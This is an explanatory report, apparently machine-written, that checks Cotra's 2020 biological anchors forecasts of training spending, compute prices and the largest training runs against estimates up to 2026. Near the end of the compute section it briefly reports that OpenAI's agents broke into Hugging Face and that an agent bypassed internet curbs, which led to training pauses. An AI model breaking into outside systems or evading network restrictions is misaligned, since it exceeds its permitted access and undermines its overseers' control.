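# How the biological anchors forecasts of AI inputs compared with what happened, 2020–2026

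## What did the biological anchors report forecast in 2020?

Biological anchors is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. A forecaster estimates how much computation went into producing the human brain, uses that as a guide to how much computation it will take to train a machine with similar abilities, and then works out when somebody will be able to pay for that much. The method comes from Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did.

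In an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, Cotra traced the idea of forecasting AI from the brain's computing power to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s. They expected human-level AI once a computer as powerful as a brain cost something like $1,000 or $10,000, and their dates tended to fall between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought this was too early because somebody would still have to find the program to run on such a computer. In modern machine learning, that search is the training run, and her report tries to estimate its cost.

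The draft runs to more than 200 pages with its appendices, and probably few people have read all of it, but its conclusions still spread. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, published a visual summary in 2022 and said the report had probably strongly influenced many AI safety researchers. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky called it the most informative forecast he had found on the subject, though he added that its complexity and many uncertain assumptions made it less reliable. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, so he was not a neutral judge of the report.

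Most of Cotra's draft is about the brain. A smaller part forecasts spending, chips and algorithms. Its figures for 2020, 2021 and 2025 can now be compared with what happened.

### How the model works

Cotra's working definition of "transformative AI" was AI that would make the world economy double every two and a half years, instead of about every 25. Her model considered only a single trained system that would have this effect if many copies of it were put to work everywhere. She used the date when somebody could afford to train such a system as a proxy for the date of transformative AI. She told Filan that this date could be too late, because a collection of specialised systems might have the same effect before any single model could, or too early, because a shortage of data or suitable training environments might cause delay.

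The report measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on a computer. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. The numbers are so large that forecasters write them with an "e" for the power of ten, so 4e17 means 4 times 10 to the 17th.

On one side of the model stands the requirements distribution, a probability distribution over the FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. On the other side stands the compute that the best-funded project could buy in a given year:

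affordable compute in year t = dollars spent on the largest training run in year t × FLOP per dollar in year t

Better algorithms lower the requirement as time passes:

compute required in year t = compute required with 2020 algorithms ÷ algorithmic gain between 2020 and year t

The model counts training as affordable once effective compute (dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain) reaches the 2020 requirement. Multiplying by the algorithmic gain is equivalent to lowering the requirement by the same factor. Cotra treated effective compute as a single path through time and put the uncertainty into the requirement, so the probability that training is affordable in a given year is the share of the requirements distribution that effective compute has already passed.

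That distribution combines six hypotheses, called anchors, about what in biology corresponds to a training run. The lifetime anchor equates training with all the computation a human brain does on the way to adulthood. The evolution anchor equates it with the computation done in nervous systems since the first neurons appeared. Three neural network anchors start from the brain's computation per second and assume a model with the ratio of parameters (the values that training adjusts) to computation typical of networks in 2020. They then use measured scaling trends to estimate how much data a model of that size needs. These three differ in whether they assume a short, medium or long effective horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. The genome anchor also starts from the brain's computation per second, but gives the model only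 as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and assumes a long horizon.

For the neural network anchors Cotra wrote the training requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in a second. H is the number of subjective seconds in one effective horizon, and P is the number of parameters. K and α are constants from the scaling trends, and K·P^α is the amount of data the model must see, measured in effective horizons. Cotra named H as her biggest source of uncertainty, since she found values from one second to several years plausible. The combined estimate from all six anchors spans about 22 orders of magnitude. She also assigned a 10% probability to every anchor being far too low.

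### The forecasts that anyone can check

Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and more slowly after that, so the model's long-run curves begin in 2025. Her reference point was AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, which took about 1.3e23 FLOP, or roughly $1 million at her prices. She guessed that some unpublished model had already cost two to eight times as much. Rising from there to $1 billion in 2025 meant doubling the cost of the largest run about every six months, which she judged consistent with the recent pace and with what companies such as Google could afford. She thought it quite likely that somebody would finish a run costing at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and one costing at least $80 million by the end of 2021. Her conservative figure for 2025 was $300 million.

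These forecasts cover only the cost of compute for the final training run. Cotra guessed that a whole project, including salaries, data and smaller experiments, would cost two to ten times as much. The forecasts date a run from its completion, even if the developer never publishes it.

For the years after 2025, Cotra reasoned backwards from 2040. Microsoft and Alphabet each held more than $100 billion in cash, and a large technology company might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project. This suggested total budgets in the hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, with about $100 billion for the final training run. For spending to grow from $1 billion to $100 billion in fifteen years, it must double roughly every two years. She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy, based on the Manhattan Project (about 1.7% of a year's GDP over five years)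 and the Apollo programme (about 3.6% over its four peak years). Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* put that cap at $233 billion for the United States in 2021. Spending on Cotra's path would not reach the cap until the early 2040s, so the cap does not affect comparisons made in 2026.

Her price forecast was a compromise between two past trends. Computation had become cheaper quickly for decades, then more slowly between 2008 and 2018. She took the recent trend as better evidence of diminishing returns but would not extrapolate ten slow years across a much longer future. A technical adviser had also told her that Nvidia's new A100 chip fitted a doubling of performance per dollar every 2 to 2.5 years better than one every 3.5 years. She expected a further one-off gain of about six times from chips specialised for deep learning. She forecast 4e17 FLOP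 per dollar in 2025, after allowing for chips being idle much of the time, with the price halving every 2.5 years. Extrapolating that rate back to 2020 gives 1e17 FLOP per dollar, which roughly agrees with her price estimate for AlphaStar. In 2022 she raised her 2025 figure nearly tenfold.

Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on work by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image classifiers. They found that the best 2019 design needed about 44 times less compute than the 2012 original to reach the same accuracy, so the compute required halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, with the exact rate and the limit on total progress depending on the anchor. Image classification is a narrow task with a clear score that researchers can work on directly, but they can't do this for a transformative task that no model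 has yet performed.

| Input | Forecast level | Forecast rate | Same rate as a yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | at least $20 million by end-2020; at least $80 million by end-2021; $1 billion in 2025 (conservative case $300 million) | doubles about every 2 years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP | × 1.41 |
| FLOP per dollar | 4e17 in 2025 | price halves every 2.5 years | × 1.32 |
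| Affordable training compute (the product of the two rows above) | 4e26 FLOP in 2025 | doubles about every 1.1 years after 2025 | × 1.87 |
| Compute needed for a fixed result | set by the requirements distribution | halves every 2 to 3.5 years | ÷ 1.22 to ÷ 1.41 |

The affordable-compute row and the yearly multiples are arithmetic on Cotra's inputs.

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a comparison Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute, gives Cotra's doubling time for spending as 2.5 years, but Cotra's text and the accompanying template spreadsheet both give about 2. The numbers probably come from different files. Cotra released a template for readers to fill in with their own views, and separate sheets with her best-guess, conservative and aggressive forecasts. Hadshar describes the 2.5 as the entry in Cotra's model for the doubling time in 2025, and Cotra,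 who reviewed the comparison, agreed that it made sense to apply it from 2025 onwards. This suggests that the figure came from one of the completed sheets, though Hadshar does not identify which. The reasoning about 2040 doesn't settle it either, because a hundredfold rise in fifteen years implies a doubling every 2.26 years, which could be rounded to 2 or 2.5.

The choice between a two-year and a 2.5-year doubling time hardly affects a check made in 2026. Spending grows by 41% a year with the first and 32% with the second, and estimates of training costs are much too rough to tell these apart. The choice matters more by 2040, when spending that starts at $1 billion in 2025 would reach $181 billion with a two-year doubling time and $64 billion with a 2.5-year one. Cotra argued for two years in her text, so that is the fairer figure to judge her forecast by.

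In 2040, after six more price halvings, Cotra's $100 billion would buy 2.6e30 FLOP, at 2.6e19 FLOP per dollar. Twenty years of algorithmic progress would multiply that by about 50 if the compute requirement halves every 3.5 years, or by about 1,000 if it halves every 2 years, assuming progress hits no ceiling. Effective compute in 2040 would therefore be between 1.3e32 and 2.6e33 FLOP. This 20-fold gap comes from Cotra's own range for algorithmic progress, the input she had studied least.

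### How sure Cotra was

"I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," Cotra wrote, and she had spent less time on this than on any of the model's other three main components. She saw massive room for judgment in how far to lengthen the measured halving times, and expected some readers to think she should have shortened them.

Cotra called her hardware price estimates "unusually unstable" and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. She had interviewed no hardware experts and had not read the industry's own forecasts. Of all the numbers in the report, she considered these the "most likely to be knowably mistaken", meaning that somebody probably already had better information. Hadshar reasonably summarizes this as Cotra's least robust forecast, but Cotra thought most of her other estimates had far more absolute uncertainty. She regarded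 the price forecast as most solid until about 2040 and much less certain after that.

She gave no overall level of confidence for the spending forecast, but her wording was less confident for later dates. She called the $20 million and $80 million runs "quite likely", and wrote that she "would guess" a project in 2040 would spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

Ajeya Cotra presented these forecasts in an unfinished draft. In her announcement, she wrote that the quantitative estimates were "very much in flux", that many inputs were not well pinned down, and that she had focused mostly on the structure of the framework. She asked readers not to share the key graphics on social media. The forecasts still contained errors despite her warnings, and people used the numbers for years, but she did not present the 2025 figures as firm predictions.

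### What the model gave out

Cotra's best-guess inputs gave about an 8% chance that somebody could afford the compute for a transformative model by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. (Epoch AI gives 47% for 2050.) The probability reached 10% in 2031 and 50% in 2052. Cotra rounded her median for transformative AI itself to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision.

Open Philanthropy cared more about the early part of that curve than about the median. Karnofsky had written in 2016 that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within twenty years, and Cotra told Filan that the most relevant question for the organisation's decisions was whether there was a plausible case for its arrival in the next ten to twenty. She also trusted the model least for the early years. Karnofsky notes that she thought it probably overstated the chance of transformative AI over the next few years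 and understated it more than fifty years out. A few years leave little time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, while over half a century researchers would probably find cheaper approaches than scaling up the methods of 2020.

An input is likewise too conservative if reality moved faster than the forecast, which makes the model's date too late, and too aggressive if reality moved more slowly.

### The level test and the rate test

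A forecast such as "4e17 FLOP per dollar in 2025, with the price halving every 2.5 years" contains two claims, a level and a rate, and either can be wrong on its own. The level test divides the measured value on a given date by the forecast value. Because the quantities grow exponentially, the result is naturally stated in orders of magnitude, so a measured value ten times the forecast is one order of magnitude above it. The rate test compares growth per year. A doubling time of T years is a yearly multiple of 2^(1/T), so halving times, doubling times and growth percentages can all be compared on one scale. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review of the forecasts, gives them as yearly multiples.

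If Cotra had priced the wrong chip in 2020 but forecast the trend correctly, every later level would be off by the same factor, but the rate of change would be right. If spending had jumped to $1 billion in 2022 and stayed there, the forecast level for 2025 would match, but the forecast path would have been wrong in almost every year.

An error in the level of effective compute shifts the model's long-range dates by a roughly constant amount, but an error in the growth rate compounds. With Cotra's inputs, effective compute grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.6 a year after 2025, so a level that is ten times too low makes the dates about two and a half years too late for as long as that growth continues. If the price of computation halved every 2 years instead of every 2.5, it would differ by a factor of 2 after ten years and nearly 6 after twenty-five.

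Cotra's forecast that spending would double every two years can also be tested against less data, because it starts in 2025 and leaves little more than a year of data by late 2026. Her rates for prices and algorithms build on trends that were already under way in 2020, so they can be tested over a longer period. The date "2025" is also imprecise. Her spreadsheet labels it the start of the period, but spending that doubles every six months is four times higher in December than it was the December before, so the month chosen can determine whether the level of spending matches her forecast of a billion-dollar run.

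## Did the largest training runs use as much compute as forecast?

Cotra forecast spending and FLOP per dollar separately and did not emphasize their product, although her model uses it. Her central spending forecast of $1 billion, at 4e17 FLOP per dollar, implies 4e26 FLOP for the largest training run of 2025. Her conservative spending forecast of $300 million implies 1.2e26 FLOP. The central figure is about 3,000 times the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaStar.

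The number of operations in a training run is easier to check than the two figures multiplied to forecast it, spending and operations per dollar. Companies seldom reveal what they paid for a run, and the amount depends on how an accountant spreads the price of the chips over their working life. Outsiders can often roughly estimate the number of operations, which depends only on what the chips did.

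### How to estimate the compute of a closed model

Training compute is simple to estimate when a developer publishes the size of a model and of its training data. A transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, needs about six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it trains on: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so the run took 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or about 3.1e23 FLOP.

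Most leading developers no longer publish these numbers. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of more than 3,200 machine learning systems and their training compute, can still make an estimate from the hardware:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of one chip × seconds of training × utilisation

The number of chips usually comes from company statements or press reports, and Epoch also tracks data centre construction through satellite images and permits. The manufacturer publishes the chips' peak speed. The length of the run may come from an announcement, a leak, or the gap between two known dates. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain in practice. They fall short of the peak because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Cotra assumed utilisation of about a third in 2020, and Hadshar quotes her as thinking in 2022 that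 it had risen to perhaps a half.

OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's training compute. According to leaked figures, the run used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at roughly a third of their peak speed of 3.12e14 FLOP/s each. If those figures are accurate, a 95-day run would have used 2.1e25 FLOP, which is also the figure in Epoch's database.

In such an estimate, the chip count might be off by 25%, the length of the run by 50% and utilisation by 30%. If these errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of about 1.7. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 2.4, so the true value behind an estimate of 5e26 could be anywhere between 2e26 and 1.2e27.

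A worse mistake is to misjudge which chips a company used to train the model. The company may run several jobs on one cluster, or spread one job over several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5, across multiple clusters.

These problems affect growth rates less than levels, because an error that changes every model's estimate by the same factor cancels out in a ratio. Epoch AI left utilisation out of its analysis of what drives the growth of training compute because the trend in utilisation was small and the sample had few models.

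### The record from GPT-3 to Grok 4

| Model | Developer and release date | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Cotra's 4e26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, mid-2020 | 3.1e23 | 0.0008 |
| PaLM | Google, April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 0.006 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 0.05 |
| Grok 3 | xAI, February 2025 | 4.6e26 | 1.15 |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5e26 | 1.25 |

The last column is arithmetic. The figures for GPT-4 and both Grok models are outside estimates, with the errors described above.

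Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute is about 25%, or 0.1 orders of magnitude, above Cotra's implied forecast of 4e26 FLOP. That difference is well within the estimate's error, so the true figure could be above or below the forecast. It probably isn't below the conservative forecast of 1.2e26 FLOP, because Epoch's estimate would have to be more than four times too high.

The timing also fits a forecast for the start of 2025. xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so most of its training must have happened around the turn of the year. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which each peak at about 1e15 FLOP/s, would take 116 days to do 4e26 FLOP. By late 2024 xAI had a cluster of about that size in Memphis.

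The table gives only a lower bound, because Cotra's forecast also covers runs that nobody published. She had guessed that unpublished runs were two to eight times the size of AlphaStar. If an unpublished run in 2025 exceeded Grok 4 by the same ratio, it would have used between 1e27 and 4e27 FLOP, but nobody outside the companies has shown that such a run existed.

Her compute milestones for 2020 and 2021 were too aggressive, though the largest runs had caught up with her path by 2025. At her own prices, the run of at least $20 million that she thought quite likely by the end of 2020 would have used between 2e24 and 2.6e24 FLOP, depending on whether the 2025 price applies to the start or the end of that year. Google announced PaLM, the first model in the table to reach this level, sixteen months after the end of 2020. The $80 million run by the end of 2021 would have used between 1.1e25 and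 1.4e25 FLOP. OpenAI finished training GPT-4, which passed that level, in August 2022.

In 2022 Epoch AI projected the compute of the largest training run directly from past growth in training compute, without estimating spending and price separately. Its median for 2025 was 10^25.9, or 7.9e25 FLOP, with a range from 2.1e25 to 1.4e26. Grok 4 used more than six times the median and more than three times the top of the range. Epoch had two more years of data than Cotra, so its miss gives some idea of how hard 2025 was to forecast. One likely reason for the miss is that the projection started too low. Working back from the 2025 median at the fourfold yearly growth that Epoch assumed for the near term gives about 1.2e24 FLOP for 2022, half of what PaLM had already used. A line fitted to many notable models will tend to run below the largest of them.

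Epoch warned that these were projections of a trend, not its considered predictions. Cotra's forecast, which she based on budgets and chip prices, was closer, partly by luck. By 2025 a billion dollars would have bought much more than 4e26 FLOP, but the largest known runs cost less than a billion, so her errors on price and spending roughly offset each other. In 2022 she raised her estimate for 2025 to 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar, which implied 3.8e27 FLOP for a billion-dollar run, nearly eight times the compute used to train Grok 4.

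### Growth up to 2025

A forecast can be right about the level of compute in a given year but wrong about how fast compute grew to reach it. The growth rate Cotra expected depends on the starting point used to calculate it.

| Path | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|
| Cotra: from AlphaStar's compute in 2020 to 4e26 in 2025 | 5.0 |
| From GPT-3 in mid-2020 to Cotra's 4e26 in 2025 | 3.6 to 4.7 |
| Cotra: from a $20 million run at the end of 2020 to 4e26 in 2025 | 2.9 to 3.5 |
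| Cotra: after 2025 | 1.87 |
| Measured: from GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 4.2 |
| Measured: frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5 (90% interval 4 to 6) |

The ranges in the first column of numbers arise because "2025" could mean January or December. Everything but the last row is arithmetic.

If AlphaStar is the starting point, Cotra's forecast matches the measured trend almost exactly. She expected spending to double every six months, or quadruple each year, and falling prices to add another 32% a year, so that compute would grow a little over fivefold annually. Epoch's central estimate for frontier language models is fivefold. If her $20 million milestone is the starting point, the forecast growth is too slow, but only because the milestone was too high. If no run that large existed in 2020, the largest runs started smaller and grew faster than she forecast.

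Cotra's growth rate was also a judgment that she could easily have got wrong. To support her spending path, she cited OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute*, which, according to Hadshar, found a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year. Five years of that growth from AlphaStar would have given 1.3e28 FLOP in 2025, about 27 times what Grok 4 used. Epoch AI wrote in its summary of her report that OpenAI's growth figure was too aggressive, and that there was evidence the trend was already breaking when OpenAI published the figure. Cotra had roughly halved the yearly multiple, from tenfold to fivefold, which turned out to be about right.

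Epoch AI's estimates of growth in training compute have changed little since 2022, when it found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year from 2010. Its later analysis of a larger database found growth of four to five times a year for notable models, frontier models, top language models and the top models of leading companies. Epoch's *Data on AI Models*, last updated in September 2025, gives 4.4 times a year for notable models since 2010. For frontier models since 2020, Epoch has given 4.8 and, in its most recent summary, roughly 5. These estimates use overlapping data, so they don't independently confirm one another. But the trend has held through several rounds of new models, and no plausible revision would lower it to the rate Cotra forecast for the years after 2025.

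That agreement covers only compute. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the amortised cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, less than half as fast as compute.

### Where the growth came from, and whether it can last

Cotra expected growth to slow sharply after 2025, to 1.87-fold a year, which would bring the largest run to about 9e27 FLOP in 2030. If growth instead continued at fivefold a year from Grok 4, the largest run in 2030 would use about 1.6e30 FLOP, more than 170 times as much. Whether she was right to expect a slowdown depends on what drove the earlier growth.

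Adding more chips has probably contributed the most to growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch's median estimate is that the number of chips accounts for 40% of the growth, on a logarithmic scale, among the ten most compute-intensive models at any time. If compute grows 4.8-fold a year, a 40% share amounts to 1.87-fold, the same as Cotra's post-2025 forecast for all sources together. At her forecast rate, companies could keep adding chips at the old pace only if faster chips and longer training runs stopped contributing. More realistically, they would have to slow their chip purchases considerably.

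Longer runs are the source most likely to dry up. According to Epoch AI, training runs have been getting longer by about 1.4 times each year, and this accounts for about a third of the growth in compute since 2020. (The two figures don't quite agree: growth of 1.4-fold would be about a fifth of 4.8-fold on a logarithmic scale, and a third would need nearly 1.7-fold.)

Training runs cannot keep getting longer for much more time, because a developer who starts too early trains with old chips and old methods. Suppose chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of G every year, and the developer must finish by a fixed date and cannot change chips or algorithms once training starts. Starting s years from now with a deadline T years away gives effective training proportional to (T − s) × G^s, which is largest when the run lasts 1/ln(G) years. Epoch AI uses yearly progress of 3-fold in algorithms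 and 1.35-fold in hardware, so G is about 4 and the longest worthwhile run is 8.6 months. On current trends, runs would reach that limit around May 2027, though Epoch's interval runs from August 2025 to September 2029. Developers can partly avoid the limit by changing methods or adding chips mid-run, so it is only approximate.

Astral Codex Ten lists run length as a factor that Cotra ignored, which is a little unfair because her spending forecast covers the whole final run. On the same chips, a run that lasts twice as long costs about twice as much, so the spending forecast already accounts for longer runs. Omitting run length does matter when estimating the size of a training run from a forecast of data centre size.

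If training runs stopped getting longer but other trends continued, compute would still grow between 2.8-fold and 3.4-fold a year, depending on which of Epoch's two figures for run length is right. By 2030 the largest run would then use between 9e28 and 2.4e29 FLOP, 10 to 26 times what Cotra's path gives. Epoch's 2022 projection assumed that growth would gradually slow towards the pace of Moore's law, the old trend in which computing power doubled about every 20 months, but its median for 2030 was still 4.7e28 FLOP, five times Cotra's figure. Astral Codex Ten's review uses a growth rate of 3.6-fold a year for real compute, based partly on what companies plan to build.

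### Why the record is harder to read after 2025

These comparisons are of limited use for the newest runs because, by early October 2026, no solid estimate of training compute was available for any closed model released that year. In September, Epoch still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. With fivefold annual growth, the largest run would have reached about 3.7e27 FLOP by October. Cotra's slower path gives between 6.5e26 and 1.2e27 FLOP for the same month. Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP is below both.

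The stalled public record could mean that growth has dropped below even Cotra's rate, but it could just as well mean that companies now reveal less. The chips for a larger run exist. Epoch estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, it could do 2.4e27 FLOP in 100 days, nearly five times Grok 4 and twice the top of Cotra's range for October 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has used that much of one site for a single model.

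The link between the largest run and the best model has also weakened. Epoch researchers judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. GPT-4.5 relied mainly on pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers explained that OpenAI could get more improvement for its money by giving a smaller model much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. GPT-5 doesn't change the comparison with Cotra's forecast, which was for the largest run rather than the most capable model. But somebody who tracked only OpenAI's flagship models would see the trend bend downwards in 2025.

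Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to estimate. Counting six FLOP per parameter per token works when a model trains once on a known amount of text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, often many for each task, and developers rarely disclose how many. Analysts must decide how much of this compute to include, and two estimates for the same model can differ because one covers only pre-training.

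Experiments use still more compute. Epoch has estimated that most of the compute OpenAI used for research in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of released models. Cotra had allowed for this in her guess at the cost of a whole project. But the date at which somebody could train a transformative model depends on how much compute a project could afford, and she used the largest actual run as a stand-in for that. If a company owns enough chips for a 2e27 run but uses them for thousands of smaller ones, the largest run on record stays the same size while the amount of compute a project could afford keeps rising.

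In 2026 developers also chose to pause or delay some training. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and had held its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. This followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI had stopped further training with tool use for its most capable models.

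Short pauses barely change the size of the largest run on this scale. When compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week pause leaves the largest run about 6% smaller than it would have been, which is far less than the error in any estimate. A three-month pause leaves it smaller by a factor of 1.5, and a one-year pause by a factor of five. Of the three pauses, only OpenAI's September pause could become a visible break in the trend. It had no announced end date, because the company said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Cotra's model does not account for developers choosing to delay runs they can afford.

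### Level about right, later rate probably too slow

Cotra's forecast of 4e26 FLOP for 2025 was about right. The best estimates of the largest known run are 15% to 25% higher, and the uncertainty in those estimates is several times larger than that gap. The close match depended on luck, because her errors on spending and price had opposite effects on the compute forecast.

Her rate up to 2025 was also about right if measured from AlphaStar, but too slow if measured from the $20 million run she expected in 2020, which nobody is known to have made. Her rate for the years after 2025 is much more likely to prove too slow. For it to be right, growth would have to fall from about fivefold to less than twofold a year, and only part of that fall could come from training runs no longer getting longer. This judgment was still untested in October 2026. A reliable estimate for one of the large closed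 models of 2026 would test it. A run of 3e27 FLOP or more would put her forecast well behind, while one close to 1e27 would mean that the slowdown she expected had begun.

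## Did a training run cost a billion dollars by 2025?

Probably no training run had cost a billion dollars by 2025, using Cotra's definition of cost. The most expensive run of 2025 with a usable public estimate is Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about $490 million, roughly half of Cotra's central forecast. Estimates for a single model can differ twentyfold because people count different things, so a fair comparison has to use her definition.

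### Why Cotra expected a billion

Cotra's path to $1 billion relied on the trend in OpenAI's 2018 post, which measured compute rather than money. If each dollar bought about a third more compute every year, OpenAI's trend implies that spending grew more than sevenfold a year, compared with Cotra's fourfold. In *AI and Compute*, a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology with the same title as OpenAI's post, Lohn and Musser argued that developers could not sustain the growth rate OpenAI reported in 2018 for long, partly because training was so expensive, and that a slowdown might already have begun.

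She also argued, in passages that Hadshar quotes, that there was enough excitement about deep learning for several companies to spend a few hundred million dollars on a run even if it produced little beyond promising research results. That supports her conservative figure of $300 million better than it supports $1 billion, because a company spending a billion would presumably want some income from it.

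Cotra guessed that companies had already trained unreleased models at two to eight times AlphaStar's cost. She had in mind models such as the ones behind Google Assistant or Google Translate, whose training costs outsiders could not check. If spending started from $8 million instead of $1 million, it would need to grow only 2.6-fold a year to reach $1 billion in 2025.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs*, which takes its 2020 costs mainly from Cotra's supplement, reaches the same order of magnitude by comparison with the budgets of other sciences. A Mars lander costs $1 billion to $3 billion, and the Large Hadron Collider costs about $1 billion a year to run. If deep learning became a field like these, budgets for its largest runs might gradually rise to a similar level. This comparison makes a billion-dollar run plausible but doesn't show when it would happen.

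In August 2022 Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed "a little less likely" than when she wrote the report, because a market downturn had hit technology companies especially hard. The largest known run did fall short of a billion dollars, but the downturn turned out to be a poor reason to expect this, since technology companies went on to spend far more on AI.

### What GPT-4 cost, counted five ways

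The crudest measure of what GPT-4 cost to train is the price of the whole cluster, which can be estimated from leaked details of its hardware. Cottier and colleagues put the price of an A100 chip at $15,000 in 2020. They multiply this by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server and by 1.23 to cover the network between servers, which comes to about $30,600 per chip. For 25,000 chips, that is about $770 million, close to their published estimate of $800 million.

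The chips were still useful after GPT-4 finished training, so charging the run for all of them overstates its cost. Amortised cost charges it only for the value that the chips lost during the run. Cottier and colleagues assume that chips lose value at the rate at which newer ones improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its price after one year. The formula is

amortised cost ≈ value of a chip when training starts × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.14 × ln 10

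where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. By the time GPT-4's training started in 2022, an A100 bought in 2020 had fallen to about $17,300. Running 25,000 chips for 95 days takes 57 million chip-hours, and the formula gives $36 million. Electricity brings that to roughly the $40 million that Cottier and colleagues publish.

The hourly price of renting chips also has to cover the owner's other costs and profit. Across many models, training costs calculated from public rental prices are about twice the amortised cost, which would put GPT-4 at around $80 million.

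These figures leave out experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run, with a median of 2.2, and put GPT-4's hardware cost over its whole development at $90 million. For the four models they studied in detail, pay and equity for researchers and engineers made up 29% to 49% of development costs, and hardware made up 47% to 64%.

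| What the price covers | GPT-4 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Final run: amortised hardware and electricity | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Final run: cloud rental | about $80 million | twice the amortised cost, the average ratio |
| All development: amortised hardware | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| All development: hardware, electricity and staff | $140 million to $190 million | arithmetic on their cost shares |
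| Purchase of the whole cluster | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

Cotra's $1 billion is the cost of renting the computation for the final training run. She based her price of computation on the hourly rent of Nvidia's V100 chip, about $1, and later noted that big companies pay two to three times less. Cloud rental is therefore the closest match to her forecast, and amortised cost is a reasonable lower figure for a company that owns its chips or has negotiated a discount. Her forecast doesn't cover the price of buying a cluster, a measure by which OpenAI had nearly reached $1 billion in 2022.

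Only a few developers have published enough to check these methods. Meta's logbook for OPT-175B, a model it built to replicate GPT-3, records 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million. The rental method gives $1.5 million for that run and the amortised method $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, the final run's share of the budget was about $1.2 million. The rental method gives $2 million for that run and the amortised method $0.8 million to $0.9 million. Two small models are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that the rental method greatly overestimates costs.

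### The $20 million and $80 million runs

AIwire (2020) quoted an estimate of nearly $4 million for training GPT-3. The calculation assumed 155 years on a single V100, with no time lost while chips communicated, so it must have used a rental price of almost $3 an hour. Cotra's 2020 price assumes a lower rent but allows for idle chips, and gives about $3 million. These estimates are between a seventh and a fifth of the $20 million that she thought somebody would quite likely have spent by the end of 2020.

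The forecast could still have been right if an unreleased model cost five to seven times as much to train as GPT-3, which is within Cotra's guess of two to eight times. No such run has become public in the six years since. The forecast was also for only months ahead, which left little time for costs to depart from the trend.

The forecast of an $80 million run by the end of 2021 is harder to defend, because such a run would have had to cost at least 20 times as much as GPT-3. Even PaLM probably cost less than the lower milestone. At the compute price that Cotra's forecast gives for early 2022, it would have cost about $14 million. One team in the 2022 forecasting tournament that Hadshar analysed remarked that training costs seemed to have been stuck at around $10 million for several years.

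Measured in rental terms, GPT-4 then passed both milestones at once. It cost about $80 million and reached the 2021 figure in August 2022, eight months late. On the amortised count it cost half as much, and a later model was the first to reach the 2021 figure.

The two milestones also imply faster growth than the billion-dollar forecast does. If spending had reached $80 million at the end of 2021 and kept doubling every six months, it would have passed $1 billion in late 2023. To reach $1 billion only in 2025, its growth had to slow to between 1.9-fold and 2.3-fold a year, depending on the month in which it got there. So Cotra expected spending to grow quickly in 2020 and 2021 and more slowly after that. The actual pattern was closer to the reverse, as the cost of published runs grew little for a couple of years and then jumped sharply.

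### The record from GPT-4 to 2026

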